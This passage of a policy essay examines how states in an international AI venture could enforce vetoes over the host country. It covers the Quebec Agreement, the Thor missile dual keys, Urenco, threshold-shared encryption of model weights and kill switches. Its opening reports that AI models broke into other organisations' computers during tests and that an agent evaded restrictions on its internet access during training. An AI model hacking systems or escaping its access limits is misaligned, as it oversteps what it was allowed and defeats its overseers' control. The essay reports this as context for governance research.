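Both Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless paused some of their work after their models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after an agent evaded restrictions on its internet access during training, OpenAI paused all other training and use of tools by its most capable models. It set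 no end date and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards.

Their rivals Meta, SpaceXAI and DeepSeek kept releasing models in August, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon within a week of OpenAI's September pause. This only weakly supports the sceptic, because those companies had presumably trained the models earlier. Meta had also delayed a model over safety and security concerns, though Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down. Anthropic's pause overlapped with OpenAI's, but Anthropic may have paused because of its own security failures rather than OpenAI's example.

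On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for companies to coordinate the pace of AI development and for governments to cooperate worldwide. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed. However, the only step Anthropic and OpenAI promised to take without waiting for others was to admit outside evaluators. Companies would behave this way if each wanted a slower race but feared losing it by slowing down alone.

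Governments showed less interest in slowing AI. Trump said in late September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", although he and President Xi had just agreed to hold talks on AI. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reported in mid-October that neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seemed willing to slow down.

### Inspecting every developer first

Some proposals would deal with programmes outside the venture before starting a joint project, or at the same time. During the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors would locate AI chips around the world and check how their owners use them. A veto in any joint project that followed would be much more effective than one today, because inspectors would already be watching for attempts to train the blocked model elsewhere.

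In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes combining inspection with a project led by the United States and its allies. An international agency would check each country's rules for AI developers, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. Many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, so a few governments could enforce the rule. The allied project would begin as a pilot, grow gradually and absorb the remaining projects before seeking agreements with adversaries.

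The venture would also learn from inspection how large its lead was. Epoch AI and CAISI can compare only the models they know about, and an outsider might be keeping a better one secret. Members deciding on a six-month veto would want to know whether the nearest outsider was two months behind or eight.

But inspections could take too long to set up. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet, and Belfield expects institutions like these to take years or decades to build. Meanwhile, private companies would keep training larger models, and no group of states would have a vote on them. A venture could start sooner if its members accepted inspection of their own companies first and used access to chips to bring others in. Its vetoes would have to be short until the inspectors covered its main rivals.

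The pauses of 2026 could help show how outsiders respond. If OpenAI's September pause lasts for several months, researchers could compare its rivals' progress over the following year with their progress before the pause. If the rivals slowed down, perhaps because they had less to copy or became more cautious, a veto would delay AI for longer than the lag alone suggests. If they advanced at the same speed or faster, the sceptic's calculation would be about right. Researchers would have to allow for the new chip controls, which could slow Chinese developers at the same time.

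A venture could collect better evidence once it existed. It could run the same private tests on outside models every three months, with separate results for hacking, biology and AI research. Before each vote, it could give members the latest estimate of the lag between its own models and outside ones. It could also record whether members that lost a vote then bought more chips for national programmes or called their researchers home.

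## Can a veto bind the state that hosts the computers?

A member that wants to defy a veto can leave the venture and try to build the blocked model at home, but the state that hosts the data centres could defy it without leaving. Its police control the sites and many of the staff are its citizens, so after losing the vote it could order the staff to start a training run or copy a model's weights. The other members may therefore need a physical means of enforcing their veto, such as a key without which nobody can run the model.

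The host can enforce its own veto because it can always cut the power. The regulator that halted ITER's assembly, for example, was an agency of France, which hosts the reactor. A veto that other states hold over the host is harder to enforce.

### Britain's veto over the atomic bomb

In August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943) barred each country from using the bomb against third parties, or giving them information about it, without the other's consent. The two leaders also agreed that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste wartime resources. The United States paid most of the cost and built the main plants and the bombs on its own territory, so it could physically have used the bombs without Britain's consent.

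The United States asked for Britain's consent anyway. On 30 April 1945 Field Marshal Wilson, who represented Britain on the joint policy committee in Washington, warned London that the Americans would soon need an answer. Churchill approved the text of the consent on 1 July, after some discussion of its form. According to the US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945), Wilson told the committee of Britain's consent three days later, and it simply "took note" that the two governments agreed. The consent covered any atomic attack on Japan, so Britain had no separate vote on Hiroshima or Nagasaki.

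The British official historians, John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing, concluded that Britain was too weak to do more than approve what the Americans wanted, and that it hoped its cooperation would be rewarded after the war. Hymans (2009), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, gives more weight to Churchill, who favoured using the bomb and kept nearly everyone else out of the discussion. Three of his closest advisers on the bomb had reservations about using it without more diplomacy first. One of them, the ambassador Lord Halifax, went to the US Secretary of War on his own initiative to suggest giving Japan 48 hours' warning. When another, Sir John Anderson, asked Churchill to inform more of the government, Churchill wrote in the margin, "What can they do about it?"

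Britain never refused, so nobody found out whether the United States would have respected a refusal. But the episode shows that one leader may give a country's consent before its experts have examined the question, and no key could prevent that. An AI venture could require each government to consult its own evaluators before it votes.

### How Britain lost its veto

Secrecy made the wartime promises fragile. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full atomic collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it. After Roosevelt died, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of the agreement and had to ask Britain for one.

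By November 1947 two leading US senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, knew of the British veto and wanted to end it. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records a meeting at which Robert Lovett of the State Department explained that Britain had wanted a say because it feared retaliation if the United States used the bomb in a European war. Lovett planned to scrap the veto and obtain most of Britain's uranium. Vandenberg said that if this failed he would propose conditions on long-term American aid to Britain.

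On 7 January 1948 the United States, Britain and Canada replaced the Quebec Agreement with an informal arrangement that left out the veto. In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948), Lovett told Congress that the United States would also get two years of uranium production from the Belgian Congo. Britain would give up most of its stockpile of about 3,200 tons, although its negotiators had arrived with orders not to ship a single pound. In return, it got an exchange of scientific information, on terms that Lovett considered heavily favourable to the United States.

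The United States therefore persuaded Britain to give up the veto, along with a physical asset it could have withheld, and never broke the agreement. Lovett attributed the change of mind to his argument that the West's security depended on American bomb production. Britain's need for aid probably mattered too, though the two accounts don't show how much. A state that holds a key but relies on the host for money may come under similar pressure to surrender it.

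Britain did not recover the veto. *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* (1950) records that President Truman told the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether to put this in writing, and Truman refused. The public statement mentioned only Truman's desire to keep Attlee informed, and the British later deleted the promise from the copy of their minutes they gave the Americans.

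Britain was in a stronger position when it was the host. American bombers needed British airfields, and in January 1952 the two governments confirmed that using the bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision", according to the *Staff Study* (1952) in Foreign Relations of the United States. But they added that the decision would depend on the circumstances at the time, a condition that the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, calls an escape clause.

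### Two keys for the Thor missiles

For the next weapon, the two governments backed the requirement for a joint decision by splitting control of the missiles and their warheads. The United States supplied 60 Thor missiles, which could reach the Soviet Union from eastern England. Under the UK government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958), Britain would own and operate the missiles, the United States would keep custody of the nuclear warheads, and both governments would have to agree to a launch. The defence minister, Duncan Sandys, told Parliament that this meant a "joint positive decision" by governments, not military commanders, according to Hansard (1958), the official record of debates.

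Twigge and Scott (2000), in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, describe how launch orders travelled through separate British and American chains of command. A British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so either government could prevent a nuclear strike by withholding its key. A separate 1958 agreement, the subject of *A matter of joint decision*, set out how the two governments would consult each other before deciding.

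The need to launch quickly soon weakened American control. The original plan was to store the warheads away from the missiles, but preparing a missile would then have taken between 24 and 57 hours. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. A decision in May 1960 to keep the warheads fitted cut the preparation time to 15 minutes. An American official pointed out that the United States' only real remaining control was one of the firing keys. An AI venture would face the same temptation to keep a model unlocked so that its staff could restart it quickly.

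The keys also had faults. In 1960 a British officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers had to fix the problem in every missile. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways round the dual keys was "a game we all played", apparently to expose weaknesses. Twigge and Scott think that British crews could perhaps have armed the missiles without permission, but that the one American involved in a launch could hardly have overridden the British. The side with more people on the site therefore had the more secure veto, and in an AI venture that side would usually be the host.

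Britain later accepted another American promise without holding a key that could block a launch. Hansard (1983) records the defence secretary, Michael Heseltine, explaining that the United States would own and operate the cruise missiles it was about to base in Britain, under the joint-decision arrangement of 1952.

### Urenco and the spread of centrifuges

The uranium-enrichment company Urenco relies on designs that are easier to copy than a missile, and in this respect it is more like an AI venture. Its centrifuges make fuel for power stations and could also make material for bombs. Under the Treaty of Almelo, which Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed in 1970, a Joint Committee of the three governments supervises the company and must agree unanimously, so each government can block a transfer of the technology.

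The committee also has a say in the conditions for selling enriched uranium, and a sale to Brazil caused its best-known dispute. Brazil was buying reactors from West Germany and had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the late 1970s the Dutch parliament wanted firm arrangements for international storage of the plutonium that the fuel would produce. Britain and West Germany were more willing to proceed, and in 1978 the Dutch government consented despite strong opposition at home. It had limited physical means to enforce a veto, because Urenco also had a plant at Capenhurst in England. West Germany opened a third at Gronau in 1985. Spreading the plants among the members protected each member from being cut off by one host, but also made it harder for one host to enforce a refusal.

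No vote could have stopped Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, from stealing centrifuge designs in the mid-1970s and taking them to Pakistan, which used them to make material for nuclear weapons. When Urenco later built a plant in the United States, it supplied the centrifuges as "black boxes", which the American staff could run without learning how to make them. A venture does something similar when it deploys a model without releasing the weights.

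### Dividing the keys among nine founders

Forethought proposes three physical checks on the United States. The venture would put half its computing capacity in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the venture would also encrypt the models' weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them without two-thirds of the founders. The draft treaty includes the division of computing capacity, but not the switches or the encryption.

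One way to do the last of these is to encrypt the weights with a single secret key, give every founder the encrypted file, and divide only the key. The standard way to divide a key is threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The founders choose how many shares are needed to reconstruct the key, and anyone with fewer learns nothing about it.

Suppose any two of three founders should be able to recover the key, and the key is the number 7. Someone draws a line that starts at height 7 and rises by the same random amount, say 3, at each step. The founders' shares are its heights after one, two and three steps, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two founders can draw the line and trace it back to 7. One founder can't, because lines from many starting heights pass through a single point. For a six-of-nine rule, the line becomes a curve that takes six points to determine.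 Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that keeps even five shares from narrowing down the key.

Unlocking a model takes six of the nine key shares, so any four founders can prevent it by withholding theirs. No founder can do so alone, including the United States. Its 52 percent of the equity would let it block any major decision in the vote, which requires a two-thirds majority. But of the 130 groups of founders with enough shares to unlock a model, 37 do not include the United States. Six allies could decrypt a model against its wishes and run it on the half of the computers outside its territory.

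The United States would probably object to this. The founders could instead create 12 shares, give four to the United States and one to each of the eight allies, and require nine. The allies would be one share short without the United States, and the United States would need five allies. This matches Forethought's voting rule, under which a major decision needs American votes and the agreement of six founders. The allies would keep their collective veto over the use of stored models.

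The founders should also plan for lost shares. The six-of-nine rule tolerates the loss of three, but losing a fourth would make the model permanently inaccessible.

### What the keys cannot protect

A divided key, like a key held by a safety board, protects a model only in storage, because the host could copy the decrypted weights while the model was running. A model with a trillion two-byte weights fills two terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second could send out in about 27 minutes. Limiting all outgoing traffic to one megabit a second would lengthen that to about six months, but a host that controlled the building could carry the weights out on a disk.

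A new key would protect the next model, but not a copy of the last one. The keys don't help much with training either, because the weights are in use on the chips throughout the run. To stop a run, the members need to control the chips themselves, either with kill switches or by using chips that operate only under rules signed by several states.

If each founder has a kill switch that works alone, every founder can veto all the venture's work, whatever the voting rule, and can threaten a shutdown to win a concession. Having nine such switches also makes a false shutdown more likely. If a mistake or a hacker had a 1 percent chance of triggering each one in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false shutdown would be about 8.6 percent a year. Requiring two switches would reduce it to at most 0.3 percent. Requiring four would let any four founders shut down the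 computers, the same number that can keep a model locked under the six-of-nine rule.

The host might also disconnect the switch, unless the chips were built to lock down when their permission expired. Even then, the host's engineers would have physical access to the chips and might eventually bypass the lock.

If the United States seized the sites on its territory, it would have only half the venture's computers and would need about twice as long for the same training run, which would give the allies time to respond. But the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity and could also take over private data centres, which would make locating half of the venture's computers abroad a much weaker check. The allies might do more by withholding chips and chipmaking equipment, though this would hinder new data centres more than existing ones.

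### Leaving the veto with the company and its host

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and that people, funds and governments around the world buy shares in them. This model would avoid many of the difficulties above because it doesn't require the host to submit to a foreign veto. Bostrom calls it very imperfect and offers it mainly for comparison with other designs.

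The company could refuse to develop a product or to sell it to particular customers, and its host government could ban an unsafe product or stop the development of more advanced models until they met its safety standards. If several companies were competing, the government's refusal would matter more than one company's, because a rival could sell what that company had declined to sell.

Other governments could vote as shareholders and regulate AI products in their own countries, but they would have no special right to block a training run. Bostrom suggests that any one country might be allowed to own up to 20 percent of the company. A shareholder of that size would have a veto only over decisions that required more than 80 percent of the votes, and different classes of shares could give it far less than 20 percent of the votes.

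The main physical danger in this model is that the host might nationalise the company. Bostrom would have the host promise not to, preferably in laws and treaties, and would spread data centres across several countries. If the host broke its promise, other governments could, as a last resort, seize the data centres in their own territory. He also mentions that a set number of parties, acting together, might be able to disable critical hardware remotely.

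Bostrom expects established property rights to be more reliable than a new institution, partly because powerful investors would lose money if the host violated them. That is plausible when a government wants to raise revenue or favour a local firm, but less so when it believes that seizing a model would decide a war, since it might then accept the financial damage. A host that respected every shareholder's rights could also still approve a training run that endangered other countries. Bostrom's approach is easier to enforce than a joint venture largely because it gives those countries fewer rights.

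### Which vetoes need physical backing, and how to test it

Members can enforce some vetoes without a lock, by withholding their own money from a budget they have rejected or by refusing to recognise a new member or an amended charter. Physical backing matters when the host can carry out the blocked decision alone, especially if it can do so secretly or irreversibly. The table assumes that six of nine founders must agree to unlock a model, and that any four can stop the computers.

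| Blocked decision | What the host could do anyway | Physical backing | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a larger model | Start the run on its own territory | Chips that stop without renewed permission | Four founders withhold permission during a harmless run |
| Deploying a model | Run a stored copy in secret | Key shares held by all founders | Five founders try to unlock a model, and then six |
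| Sharing or releasing weights | Copy the weights while the model is running | Sealed chips and slow outgoing connections, as well as key shares | Experts with full control of the site try to remove a dummy model |

A veto over sharing or releasing weights needs physical backing the most, because one successful copy defeats it permanently, and it is also the hardest veto to back physically. The founders should therefore assume that the host could take any model running on its territory, and consider that risk when they vote on whether to train a model and where to run it.

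The tests should treat the host as an opponent. The host's best engineers would have several months and the use of the building and its power supply to try to keep a run going after the other founders had ordered it to stop. The other founders would measure how long the run continued and how much of the dummy model left the site. The locks would work only if the computers stopped before the engineers could finish the run or extract a usable copy. The venture should repeat the tests without warning whenever it changes its chips or software, since Thor's faulty keyway was discovered only after the missiles were in service.

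Passing the tests would show that the host could not easily break the locks, but it might still try. Before building anything, the founders could ask the leading state to accept such tests as a condition of receiving their money and chips. If it refused, they would know that their veto over the host depended on the host choosing to honor it.
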